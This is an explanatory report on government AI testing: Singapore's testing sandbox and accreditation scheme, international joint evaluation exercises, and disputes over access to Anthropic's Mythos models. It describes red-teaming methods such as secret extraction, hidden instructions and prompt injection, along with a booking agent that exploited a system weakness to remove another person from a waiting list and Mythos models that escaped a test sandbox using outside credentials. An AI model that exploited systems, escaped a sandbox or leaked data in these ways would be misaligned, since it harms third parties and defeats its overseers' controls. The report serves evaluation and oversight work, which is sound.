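The Singapore AI Safety Institute concentrates on AI agents and how AI behaves in different languages. It has translated safety tests with Japan's institute, worked with Canada's to study whether AI models mark answers consistently across languages, and taken part in the international network's joint tests. The page for the institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also summarises a study with South Korea's institute. The two institutes gave agents 12 realistic office and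 customer service tasks and found that an agent could complete a task correctly and still mishandle confidential data.

Some of Singapore's public research also covers applications. In a 2026 challenge, more than 80 experts from 14 countries tried to extract secrets from AI applications in English and Asian languages, and found that protection was inconsistent. IMDA's *SG AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026 Key Observations* (2026) suggests that one cause is that, in some languages, an application may not recognize that "special words" and "secret phrase" mean the same thing, so a simple question gets past its safeguards.

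The institute does not list hacking or biological weapons among its main areas of testing. In October 2026, IMDA formed a separate taskforce on the cyber risks of frontier models. The taskforce is to publish guidelines for the telecommunications and media industries by mid-2027.

### From a checklist to test software

Singapore's first testing instrument was a checklist, the AI Verify Testing Framework, which IMDA released in 2022 and extended to generative AI in 2025. According to Andrews's *Singapore offers potential blueprint for AI sandbox initiatives*, the framework has 11 principles, including transparency, safety, repeatability, fairness and human oversight. Under these principles, it lists outcomes a company should achieve, such as regular tests for possible harms. A company that completes the checklist may discover that it has never tested for bias, but it still has to run a test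 to find out whether its product is biased.

The foundation released Project Moonshot, a free, open-source toolkit for such tests, as a trial version in May 2024, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Singapore launches generative AI testing toolkit Project Moonshot* (2024). The toolkit combines benchmarks (fixed sets of questions with a marking scheme) with tools for red teaming.

The third instrument, the Starter Kit, explains which tests to choose. IMDA published a draft in May 2025 that covered four risks: hallucination (invented or incorrect answers), undesirable content, data disclosure and vulnerability to adversarial prompts. After comments from more than 60 companies, it added a fifth, bias in decision making, to IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026). An airline could test a customer service chatbot for all five:

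| Risk | Example of a test |
|---|---|
| Hallucination and inaccuracy | Ask about baggage limits and compare the answers with the airline's rules |
| Bias in decision making | Submit the same refund claim under different names and compare the decisions |
| Undesirable content | Try to provoke insults, and check that the chatbot still answers harmless questions |
| Data leakage (the draft's "data disclosure") | Ask for another passenger's booking details |
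| Vulnerability to adversarial prompts | Upload a document with a hidden instruction to ignore the chatbot's rules |

The kit is voluntary and sets no universal pass mark. Each company chooses its own threshold before it starts testing, so Singapore has left open how well an application must perform, a question that also troubled companies in Japan.

IMDA recommends at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a broader one. That is enough to find common mistakes but not rare ones. If a chatbot leaks a secret in one answer in 10,000, a test with 200 prompts has only a 2% chance of catching it.

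The kit underestimates how many prompts are needed to detect rare failures. It states that about 10,000 prompts would detect a failure rate of 0.01% with 99.99% confidence, a figure that first appeared in a testing firm's guest article in the pilot report. But 10,000 prompts would give only a 63% chance of seeing at least one such failure, and 99.99% confidence would take about 92,000. The need for so many more prompts strengthens the kit's advice to supplement fixed questions with red teaming.

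### The 2025 pilot

From February to May 2025, IMDA and the foundation ran a pilot with 16 specialist testing firms and 17 organisations that had built or deployed AI applications. Some organisations found their own testers, and the foundation matched the others with testers. About half of the 33 participants were based in Singapore.

The applications included an airport chatbot, a tool for writing software and an assistant for bankers. Each organisation decided which risks mattered most, and inaccuracy was a priority for at least 15 of the 17. The testers then had to choose a numerical measure for each risk. For a tool that screens job candidates, they compared results by sex and race. For Changi Airport's chatbot, one measure was the share of refused questions that it should have answered.

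Standard benchmarks were little help with such specific questions, and testers used them for only five applications. Thirteen of the 17 pairs had trouble finding or creating suitable test data. Most tests used a few hundred cases, and many took 50 to 100 hours of work over two to four weeks.

The report drew four main lessons. Companies should decide which risks matter before they test, expect to create their own test data, and examine the steps inside an application as well as its final answer. They can use AI models to mark the results, as 14 of the testers did, but people need to check the marking. The foundation's Shameek Kundu said the technology was not yet good enough to trust blindly, according to The Straits Times.

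IMDA and the foundation did not ask to see the test results, so the pilot produced evidence about how to test applications but no public evidence about how safe these 17 were.

### One case: a hospital's report summaries

Changi General Hospital had built an application that summarises the results of colonoscopies, examinations in which doctors look for growths called polyps in the bowel. The application extracts eight key facts, such as the number and size of the polyps, from the examination and laboratory reports. It then recommends when the patient should return, based on American medical guidelines.

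The hospital wanted to use the application widely without having a person check every summary. It already scored the summaries' quality automatically, but it was not sure the scores matched doctors' judgement. The AI Verify Foundation's *CGH x Softserve* (2025) describes how the hospital and SoftServe, a technology consultancy, looked for a better method.

The hospital first collected about 100 anonymised reports, for which medical experts had written down the correct facts and recommendation. It also changed the application's instructions so that the application listed the eight facts in a fixed format. SoftServe turned the medical guidelines into a program that could work out the right recommendation from any set of facts.

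The team designed five checks:

- Do the application's facts match the experts' facts?
- Does its recommendation match the experts' recommendation?
- Are its facts consistent with each other? If it found no polyps, for example, it should not give a size for the largest one.
- Does its recommendation follow from its own facts under the guidelines?
- Are the experts' answers consistent with the guidelines? The team did not carry out this last check during the pilot.

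The first two checks together showed that the application sometimes got a fact wrong but still made the right recommendation, a problem the second check alone would have missed. This happens because more than one fact can lead to the same advice. Suppose a patient has one large polyp and several small ones, and either finding would justify an early return. The application could overlook the large polyp and still give the right date. For a patient with only the large polyp, the same mistake could delay the next examination.

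The test also showed that SoftServe's program did not cover some unusual cases. Extracting the eight facts one at a time appeared much more accurate than extracting them all at once, which gave the hospital a possible improvement to try.

The work took about 30 hours. The scores are confidential, but even if the application had made no mistakes in 100 reports, its true error rate could still have been as high as 3%, or 300 patients in every 10,000. The team mentioned using 1,000 reports in a future test, and if the application made no mistakes in those, the upper limit would fall to about 0.3%.

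An average score can also make it easy to miss the most important mistake. An application that gets seven out of eight facts right scores 88%, but if the one it gets wrong is the number of polyps, the summary may be useless.

### Measuring longer answers

An answer in free text has no fixed list of facts to check. IMDA, Singapore Airlines and the testing firm Resaro dealt with this problem in a separate exercise on the airline's search assistant. According to Resaro's *Testing the Performance of an LLM-based Search Assistant Application*, they prepared 2,800 questions, about two-thirds of them entirely computer-generated, and used an AI model to split each answer into claims.

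Suppose the correct answer to a question about visas contains five claims. The assistant makes four, of which three are correct. Its precision, the share of its claims that are correct, is 3/4, or 75%. Its recall, the share of the correct claims that it included, is 3/5, or 60%. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × (0.75 × 0.60) / (0.75 + 0.60) = 0.67

A low precision score shows the airline that the assistant makes false statements, and a low recall score shows that it omits information. Neither measure accounts for importance, so leaving out the visa requirement lowers the score no more than leaving out the visa office's opening hours. Resaro therefore suggested weighting claims by importance in future tests.

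### The sandbox since the pilot

The pilot became a permanent sandbox on 7 July 2025. By May 2026 the programme had tested 30 applications from 14 sectors, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Real applications. Real testing. Real trust. Real impact* (2026). That total appears to include the pilot, because GovInsider's *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms* (2026) counts from February 2025 and the latest group had only 13 cases. If so, the sandbox added those 13 in its first ten months.

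The foundation still introduces companies to testers, but each company chooses its tester after commercial discussions. The company and tester have three months to finish the test and write a case study for publication. The case study explains the risks, methods and difficulties but does not have to include the scores.

Some of the newer cases have more serious consequences. One pair tested a chatbot that advises junior doctors on diagnosis and medicine doses, and another tested a chatbot that offers children early emotional support. Others tested agents for recruitment and accounting.

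### Accrediting the testers

The AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?* reports that the pilot's participants wanted a way to recognise competent testing firms. A hospital that needs an outside test may not be able to tell a thorough firm from a superficial one. Alex Leung, co-founder of the testing firm Vulcan, said many testers may simply run public question sets or generic jailbreaks against a client's system, according to The Straits Times' *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026).

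On 18 May 2026 Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development and information, announced the AI Tester Accreditation Programme. It opened on 14 October, two weeks later than planned. AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) names the first five accredited firms as AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan.

The foundation checks a firm's technical ability against guidelines such as the Starter Kit. It also examines the firm's finances, track record and capacity to do the work, and requires the firm to commit to doing business in Singapore. Accreditation is free, lasts 12 months and covers only the kinds of testing in which the firm has shown competence. The foundation may also introduce accredited firms to customers.

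The programme accredits testers, not the applications they test. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* warns that a test by an accredited firm does not guarantee an application's safety or cover later changes to it.

All five firms, or their parent companies, tested applications in the 2025 pilot, which helped shape the Starter Kit. This gave them practical experience, but it also meant they had contributed to the standard by which the foundation judged them. The programme will be a better test of the wider market once firms outside this group apply.

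### From test results to governance frameworks

Singapore's governance frameworks are advice to companies rather than law. The 2024 *Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI* has nine parts, including one on testing and assurance. The Starter Kit draws on the pilot to turn that part into practical instructions. Accreditation now gives testing firms a commercial reason to follow the kit, although no law requires them to.

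IMDA has followed a similar process for AI agents. In January 2026 it published the *MGF for Agentic AI*, which has four parts. Rajah & Tann Asia (2026) summarise these as limits on agents' access to tools and data, human approval at important points, technical controls, and information and training for users. The framework tells companies to test whether an agent carries out its task accurately, follows policy and uses its tools properly. In May IMDA added case studies from companies.

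The detailed instructions followed on 14 October in a second starter kit, for testing agents. IMDA drew on work by the sandbox and the Singapore AI Safety Institute and consulted more than 20 companies. The Straits Times' *Singapore launches new tool kit to help firms test AI agents* reports that the kit covers an agent's result as well as the data it sees and the decisions it makes along the way.

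One incident that IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, described at the launch involved an agent told to book a gym class. It found a weakness in the booking system and removed another person from the waiting list. A tester who checked only whether the agent had made progress with the booking might have passed the agent.

### Financial rules and international standards

The sandbox also lets industry regulators learn from the tests. They may observe unless the company keeps them out, and they receive its results only if the company or the tester asks to share them. A regulator can therefore learn how to test banking chatbots without seeing a particular bank's results.

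The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the financial regulator, issued principles for AI in 2018, long before the sandbox, and Andrews reports that they became the basis for its approach to AI in financial technology. In this sector, the clearest influence is that of existing rules on the tests. For example, Standard Chartered worried that its application for drafting emails to wealthy clients might write something that broke the rules on investment advice. PwC measured how often the drafts contained invented or contradictory statements, and how much they varied when the input stayed the same. In autumn 2025, the bank was still trying out the application while applying what it had learned.

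Teo hopes that industry will first develop "soft" standards from the sandbox and that these will later become formal ones. IMDA has already matched its guidance to international documents, including the risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. A company that works in both Singapore and the United States can therefore reuse much of the same evidence. This matching shows that Singapore follows international standards, but it is harder to show that its tests have changed them.

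### Do companies volunteer only their easy cases?

A company with a dangerous product has little reason to join a voluntary programme. Companies that join choose the tester, decide which risks matter most and keep the scores private. A testing firm that hopes for more work also has a reason not to upset its client. Of the pilot's 17 applications, 12 were for organisations' own staff and 12 had a person involved who could catch mistakes, which gives some support to the objection that riskier products stay out.

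However, companies do not always pay the full cost of testing. Some testers worked for free to win customers, and IMDA planned to pay part of the fees for tests done in Singapore. These arrangements reduce the cost for small companies but do not make the tester independent of the client.

The sandbox's defenders can reply that its main purpose is to learn how to test. An application qualifies only if it adds to the foundation's knowledge, for example by involving an unfamiliar risk or industry, so a company cannot enter just another easy chatbot. IMDA also gives no certificate for passing, and a company that wants to find its product's faults has less reason to ask for an easy test than one that needs a certificate to sell it.

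The later cases include advice on medicines and support for children, which makes this reply fairly convincing as a defence of the methods. But the 30 applications are still not a fair sample of Singapore's AI products. The worst products may never have entered, so nobody can use these 30 to estimate how many are safe.

Accreditation could make the problem of easy tests worse, because once customers treat a report from an accredited firm as proof of quality, a company gains more from a good score and has more reason to choose a narrow test. For example, one firm might offer to test a clinic's chatbot with 50 simple questions and another with 1,000 difficult ones. Both firms could be accredited, but the clinic's patients would learn much more from the second test. To tell the two tests apart, a buyer has to ask for the questions, the threshold and the scope of the test as well as the firm's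 name.

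## Do the institutes' tests agree with one another?

Institutes in different countries can ask the same model the same questions and get different scores. In joint exercises since 2024, some of these differences disappeared once the teams found a fault in their software. Others remained because the teams had made different but reasonable choices about how to run the test.

Most of this joint work takes place in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

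### Why the network changed its name

The network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. A main theme of its first meeting, in San Francisco, was the need for global safety standards and testing methods to avoid a "patchwork" of national rules, as Swift (2024) reported in *Need for global AI safety-testing harmony voiced at initial meeting*. The members also issued a joint statement on assessing the risks of advanced AI, according to a launch fact sheet from NIST, the US standards agency.

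CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* reports that the network's members met in San Diego in December 2025 and confirmed a new name and mandate. Governments can agree on measurement more easily than on safety, because they can count successful attacks the same way without agreeing on how many are too many. Britain and the United States had already dropped the word "safety" from the names of their institutes. After the meeting, NIST (2026) wrote that the American centre would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network.

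### Three scores for one model

In autumn 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran a pilot on Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B. They wanted to compare their methods rather than learn about the model, so they knowingly used tests that had become too easy. The results are in Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024).

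All three teams tested the model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and gave it eight worked examples. Singapore first measured a score of 89.9%, Britain 94.8% and the United States 96.4%. The teams then shared their code and read the model's answers together. They found that they had set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning and that their software extracted the final answers differently. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

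A second gap could not be fixed this way. SQuAD2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes questions that the text does not answer, to see whether the model invents an answer. The F1 scores were 82.7% for the American team, 77.5% for Singapore and 73.3% for Britain. The American team had asked the model to reason step by step and had spent longer refining its instructions. None of the scores is wrong, but the American one is a better guide to what the model can do with careful instructions, and the British one to what it does with basic ones. If a law had set a threshold of 80%, the model would have reached it only in the American test.

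A month later, the American and British institutes tested OpenAI's o1 before its release. According to NIST, they ran "separate but complementary tests". Two institutes that divide the work can cover more risks in the short time available, but neither can use its result to check the other's.

### Ten languages and an AI marker

The second exercise, in February 2025, covered ten languages. Singapore and Japan led the language tests, and Britain ran a separate set on cyber security. Members translated more than 6,000 prompts, which Singapore put to two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. The prompts tested the models' safeguards on privacy, crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. Another AI model marked the answers, and people who knew the language in question checked the marks.

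*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on average, 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. Safeguards were generally a little weaker in languages other than English, and sometimes much weaker. In Japan's own analysis, prompt injection succeeded against one model 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% of the time in English.

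The AI marker and the human markers disagreed on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin, but on 5% or less in four of the ten languages. In the most common type of disagreement, a model gave a warning followed by the harmful information, and the AI marker accepted the answer because of the warning.

An AI marker can agree with people about most answers and still miss many of the bad ones. Japan's institute examined 400 Japanese answers from each of two models. People found 81 of the first model's answers unacceptable, and the AI marker caught 41 of them. For the second model, people found 30 unacceptable answers and the marker caught 11. The marker missed almost two-thirds of the second model's unacceptable answers, even though it disagreed with people on fewer than 5% of that model's answers overall. The Japanese team thought the marker showed promise as a screening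 tool because it never rejected an answer that people accepted, but across both models it missed more than half of the harmful answers that such a tool is supposed to catch.

The people could also see the AI's marks before giving their own, which may have made them more likely to agree with it.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) criticises the exercise as "extractive collaboration". Kenya's institute marked the Kiswahili answers and wrote the analysis of them, but it did not choose the models or define the measures, and had no documented right to repeat the test. The prompts and both models are publicly available, so Kenya could run the test again if it had the computing power. The criticism of how members designed the exercise is harder to answer, although Kenya wrote ten of the fraud tasks for the next exercise.

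### Agents are harder to mark

The third exercise, in July 2025, tested agents. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *International Joint Testing Exercise* that one model passed about 46% of the tasks on average and the other about 23%.

This time, the test used two AI markers. One disagreed with people on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. Marking an agent involves judging a series of actions as well as a final answer. For instance, some agents began a harmful task and then paused to ask the user a question. People counted this as a failure, but the AI markers sometimes passed it.

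The pass rate also mixed safety with ability. Canada's team found that agents resisted hidden malicious instructions better in Farsi than in English, apparently because they were worse at carrying out instructions in Farsi. The team expects the agents to become less safe in Farsi as they become more capable.

Britain led the cyber security tests, which it ran with Australia and the EU AI Office, as the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) confirms. The three bodies gave two open-weight models the same hacking tasks and changed one condition at a time:

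| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Harder set of tasks | One model's success rate fell from about 68% to 11% |
| Higher "temperature", which makes answers more random | Clear fall for one model, little effect on the other |
| Token limit doubled to 5 million | Almost no extra successes |
| One programming tool removed | Little effect on success, but much higher token use |
| Different instructions | No significant effect |

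The token result applies to these older models, since newer ones do benefit from larger budgets.

The teams also found faults in the tests. The instructions for one task called a file "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Institutes that use the same faulty test may all get the same wrong result, so agreement between them is stronger evidence when each has built its own software.

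### Two institutes, two sets of software

In June 2026 Singapore and South Korea published a test of this kind. Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, describe how each institute wrote six office or customer service tasks, then ran all 12 in its own test environment. Both used the same three models, marking criteria and AI marker, and planned ten runs of each task. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent did everything correctly and handled all the data safely:

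| Tasks written by | Model | Singapore's software | South Korea's software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | A | 16.7% | 15.0% |
| Singapore | B | 58.3% | 35.0% |
| Singapore | C | 23.3% | 26.7% |
| South Korea | A | 21.4% | 20.0% |
| South Korea | B | 36.4% | 31.7% |
| South Korea | C | 19.2% | 18.3% |

In five of the six pairs, the two results are within five points of each other. The exception is Model B on Singapore's tasks, where the gap is 23 points. There the institutes disagreed about how often the model completed the task correctly but agreed about its safety, since it handled data safely in at least 98% of runs with either software.

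The institutes agreed less than the close pairs suggest. Singapore left out 17 of its 180 runs on the Korean tasks because the agents had reached a step limit, while South Korea left out none. On the same tasks, Model B met the most correctness criteria in Singapore's results, and Model A did in South Korea's. A regulator would conclude from either institute's results that none of the three agents was reliable, but a company choosing between Models A and B might choose differently depending on which results it used.

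The marking was much better than in 2025. The institutes broke each task into yes-or-no questions about facts, such as whether an email contained a software access key, instead of asking whether it contained "sensitive information". People checked a tenth of the runs and agreed with the AI marker on 99.3% of the questions in Singapore's runs and 95.6% in South Korea's.

### What the members agree on

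In February 2026 the network set out eight areas of agreement in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. The network agreed that before running a test, testers should decide what it is for and whether to measure a model's best or ordinary performance. They should check the results for faults and describe their methods so that others can repeat them. Reports should describe each evaluation separately and make the main findings clear to non-specialists. Testers should also state how uncertain the results are, use realistic conditions, and consider different languages and cultures.

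The members left five questions open:

- Does a test need a theory of how the ability it measures could lead to harm?
- What should testers measure first when they are short of money, people or time?
- How much should they publish about dangerous abilities?
- How flexible should a report template be?
- How should they test a whole AI system rather than just its model?

NIST called the consensus "preliminary". It is also so general that the three teams in the 2024 pilot could have followed all eight principles and still reported three different scores for SQuAD2.0.

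The network's first detailed guidance, NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), followed in July. It advises testers to mark all models' answers the same way but allows different prompts when the aim is to find each model's best performance. It also advises them to keep complete records, including the exact model version and the company that hosts it, and to refine their prompts on one set of questions and report results from another, to avoid tuning the model to the final test.

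The teams in the 2024 pilot could have traced their differences much faster with such records. But the guidance covers only automated tests of models, mostly of their capabilities. It leaves out agents, safeguards and the interpretation of results, so it does not apply to a test like Zero Energy. The members plan to focus particularly on agents in their next guidance, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

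### Accepting another country's result

Under mutual recognition, a regulator would accept a foreign test instead of repeating it. If the EU AI Office wanted to rely on a British test of a model's hacking ability, for example, the two bodies would first need to agree on the tasks, number of attempts, token limit and marking rules. Ideally, they would do this before either had seen a result, so that nobody could choose the settings that gave a convenient score.

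They would also need comparable access. A British score for a version without filters would be a poor guide to the product that European customers use. The office would have to know which version the British institute had tested, and might want to repeat a few runs. The institute's staff have non-disclosure agreements, so they might need the developer's permission to share the evidence.

Security clearance could be harder to arrange. The office would need unpublished details of the institute's most dangerous tests to check its scores, so the two sides would have to trust each other's staff vetting as well as each other's testing.

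Finally, a common reporting format would let the office find the same information in every report. The network has not agreed on how flexible such a format should be. In ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's institute wants evaluators to provide enough information for others to understand and trust their results. According to UK AISI, the Canadian institute would still withhold dangerous data sets and details of jailbreaks.

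### Why a foreign result has no legal force

Even a perfectly comparable test has legal force only where a law provides for it. Under the EU's AI Act, the AI Office or experts appointed by the Commission run the evaluation, so a British test falls outside the procedure. The AI Office could still ask the company about the British result or treat it as a reason to run its own test. No British law would let ministers stop a release because of an EU finding.

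The network's exercises were not meant to support such decisions. Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) warns readers not to treat its results as a sign that a model is safe or fit for release. Seah and colleagues did not name the models they tested.

Of the four bodies, only the EU AI Office could take enforcement action based on another body's test. By early December 2026, it had only requested information and had taken no enforcement action. Foreign tests may have influenced those requests, which the Commission has not published.

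## What happens when a model is withheld from public testers?

In 2026 Anthropic did not give Mythos 5.1 to the UK AI Security Institute, which wanted to examine it, and the EU's cyber security agency, ENISA, waited months for an earlier version, Mythos 5. Both testers needed the company's consent to get access. The European Commission gained the power to compel access in August but had not used that power by early December.

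Anthropic offers its most capable models in two forms, Fable and Mythos. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026), they are the same model with different safeguards. Fable is on general sale. Mythos has looser filters for cyber security and life sciences work, and only people and organisations that Anthropic has vetted can use it.

| Model | Launch in 2026 | UK institute | ENISA |
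|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | April | Published results within six days | Offered access in late May |
| Mythos 5 | 9 June | Had it before release | Testing it by 10 September |
| Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | Not given it before release | Not included in the September access |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Had it before release | Had it about a week after launch |
| Mythos 5.2 | November | Tested the underlying model before release | — |

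### Mythos 5.1 and the White House request

Anthropic had never before left the institute out of its pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The institute wrote to a parliamentary committee in September that no organisation outside the United States had the model, and that it was talking daily with companies including Anthropic.

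Some British officials suspected that Anthropic was acting at the request of the US government but had no confirmation, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, which retells a Financial Times report. Anthropic said in its announcement that it was working with the US government to widen access in the US and abroad as quickly as possible.

On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

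A senior US official said the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. The official also gave a second reason, quoted in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*: "they're American companies and this has been our policy with every new frontier model".

OpenAI's conduct does not fit that description well, because the British institute tested GPT-6 Astra before its release on 3 September, two days after Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1. Either the United States had finished its own review of Astra by then or it did not apply the policy to every model. The request probably explains why Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, but neither the company nor the White House has confirmed this.

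The press reports also covered Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which Anthropic and OpenAI had launched on 22 September. Losing early access to a model that is about to be released publicly is less serious than losing access to Mythos 5.1, because the institute can test the public version as soon as it appears. However, the institute loses the chance to report a weakness before release, and it may not get a version without filters.

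Outsiders cannot tell how many models the institute missed. Ministers never confirmed that it had lost access more widely. In January, Narayan had told Parliament that the government does not give ongoing updates on the models being tested.

### Access returns in October

On 12 October, Narayan announced that the institute was testing the latest models, including Gemini 4 Argon. The White House changed its position after he lobbied for access, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*, which cites The Telegraph. In his speech, Narayan credited recent talks with the US government and the developers, including a gathering hosted by the King at Dumfries House in Scotland.

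Narayan did not list every model, so his announcement does not show whether the institute ever received Mythos 5.1. The institute tested the model underlying Mythos 5.2 before its release in November, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). That test is better evidence that access had returned.

### Does one missed version matter?

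The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, suggested in his letter that the institute does not need to test every model. He wrote that its relationships let it test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps". By that standard, it missed little by not testing Mythos 5.1, since it had already examined Mythos 5 and would soon examine Mythos 5.1's successor.

Anthropic's own figures suggest that a test of Mythos 5 would have been a poor guide to how Mythos 5.1 behaved. The company tested its models in more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5 used files or credentials outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Mythos 5.1 happened to behave better than Mythos 5, but the institute could only have learned this from Anthropic or by testing Mythos 5.1 itself.

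The institute could still use Fable 5.1 as a customer and try to get past its filters. Measuring the model's full hacking ability would have been much harder, because the filters block many of the requests such a test needs. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) mentions outside testing by METR in connection with the model's ability to speed up AI research, but the company based its published assessment of the model's hacking ability on its own tests.

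### How ENISA got Mythos 5

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, it gave access to about 40 organisations, including the British institute but no EU body. After several weeks of talks, Anthropic offered ENISA access at a meeting in San Francisco in late May, and the Commission confirmed the offer on 1 June. The two sides still had to settle the terms, including what access to EU systems Anthropic would get in return, according to Info.sk's *Anthropic ponúkol EÚ prístup k svojmu obávanému AI modelu Mythos* (2026).

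The talks then ran into American export controls. Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Within a week, the US government ordered the company to cut off foreign users after learning of a jailbreak. A peer said in a House of Lords debate on 16 June that President Trump had given Anthropic less than 90 minutes to comply. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that both models were back by 1 July, with a new filter that blocked the jailbreak in over 99% of cases. But foreign institutions still did not know whether they would get Mythos.

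On 10 September the Commission announced that ENISA was testing Mythos 5. The announcement came more than three months after Anthropic's offer, and ENISA's access did not include Mythos 5.1, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026).

OpenAI gave ENISA access much sooner. Punto Informatico's *L'Europa mette alla prova Mythos 5 e GPT-6 Astra* reports that ENISA received GPT-6 Astra about a week after its launch. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Anthropic, because OpenAI was already selling Astra widely, while Anthropic restricted Mythos 5 to selected partners and had to deal with the export controls. But those controls cannot explain the whole delay, because the two sides also spent months arguing about the type and scope of ENISA's access.

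### Did the EU use its legal power?

The Commission attributed the agreement to "constructive engagement with Anthropic" and named no legal power. Article 92 of the AI Act gives regulators a right of access, but the Commission had not used it, so ENISA got access to both models by consent. Punto Informatico describes the case as one of the first uses of Article 55, but that article sets duties for providers and gives regulators no right of access.

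ENISA's purpose also differed from a regulator's. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, distinguishes between access for governments, for independent evaluators and for cyber security specialists who use a model to defend networks. ENISA is a public body, but its main job is to help EU institutions and member states resist cyber attacks. It could use Mythos 5 to find flaws in a hospital's software without checking whether Anthropic had obeyed the AI Act.

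The new law may still have helped. ENISA got Mythos 5 less than six weeks after the Commission gained the power to compel access, and a company that expects to be compelled later has a reason to give access voluntarily now. But Anthropic made its offer in May, and the United States relaxed its controls in the summer, so the timing alone does not show that ENISA got the model because of the law.

### What a legal power adds

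The AI Act applies to any provider that puts a model on the EU market, wherever its headquarters are. A legal power to require access is most useful when a company could grant access but would prefer not to. Under the voluntary system, the company can negotiate over scope indefinitely. Under the Act, the Commission can specify the version, the kind of access and the deadline, and fine the company if it misses the deadline.

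The strength of that threat depends on how much the company could lose. If a developer with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion, including €4 billion from the EU, refused access, the Commission could fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. That is €600 million, or 15% of its yearly EU sales. If the Commission took the model off the EU market, the company could lose much of the €4 billion. A company that only wanted to protect trade secrets would probably agree to a secure test.

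The company might decide differently if the US government had forbidden it to share the model. It would then have to choose between a fine in Europe and penalties in the United States, where it earns most of its money, and EU law cannot remove that conflict. Inviting European testers to the company's American offices might not help, because the export controls in June covered foreign citizens inside the United States, including those who worked for the developers.

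A White House request gives a company a weaker excuse for withholding a model than an export ban does. The September request, as the press described it, left companies legally free to share their models, although doing so risked angering the administration. If the Commission had issued an access decision then, a company that refused could hardly have argued that it could not comply. Under an export ban it could make that argument, and the Commission would have to consider whether the refusal was intentional or negligent and whether a fine was proportionate.

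Forcing a developer to provide access is not necessarily faster than relying on a voluntary agreement, because the European Commission has to follow a procedure before it can demand access. When the British institute's voluntary agreements work, the institute gets a model while the developer can still fix it.

### Models outside the European market

It can be hard to say which models the EU's power covers. Anthropic, for example, gave Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations at first, and could therefore argue that it had not put it on the EU market. The Commission could reply that Fable 5.1 was on general sale and that Anthropic itself calls the two products configurations of one model. The Commission could then use an access decision about Fable 5.1 to demand a version without filters, from which testers would learn much the same as from Mythos 5.1. No court has ruled on this argument.

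If a company released a model only in the United States and sold no other version of it in Europe, the Commission would have few grounds to act. It could perhaps step in once the model affected the EU market, as an official said in October about escaped agents. But by then a criminal in another country might already have used the model against a European hospital. A British testing law tied to sales in Britain would have the same weakness.

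Models that stay inside a company are even harder for public testers to reach. In an October report, METR estimated that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on Anthropic's safety report, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that the estimate concerned an internal model newer than the one behind Mythos 5.2. A testing regime that covers only products would miss such a model until the company decided to sell it.

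Anthropic removed some passages from METR's report before it was published, and the Commons business committee asked to see them. The company refused on 4 December, saying that the material could help other developers work faster. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), wrote back the same day to ask for a confidential copy by 11 December. He accepted that some details should stay out of the public version but objected to withholding them from Parliament.

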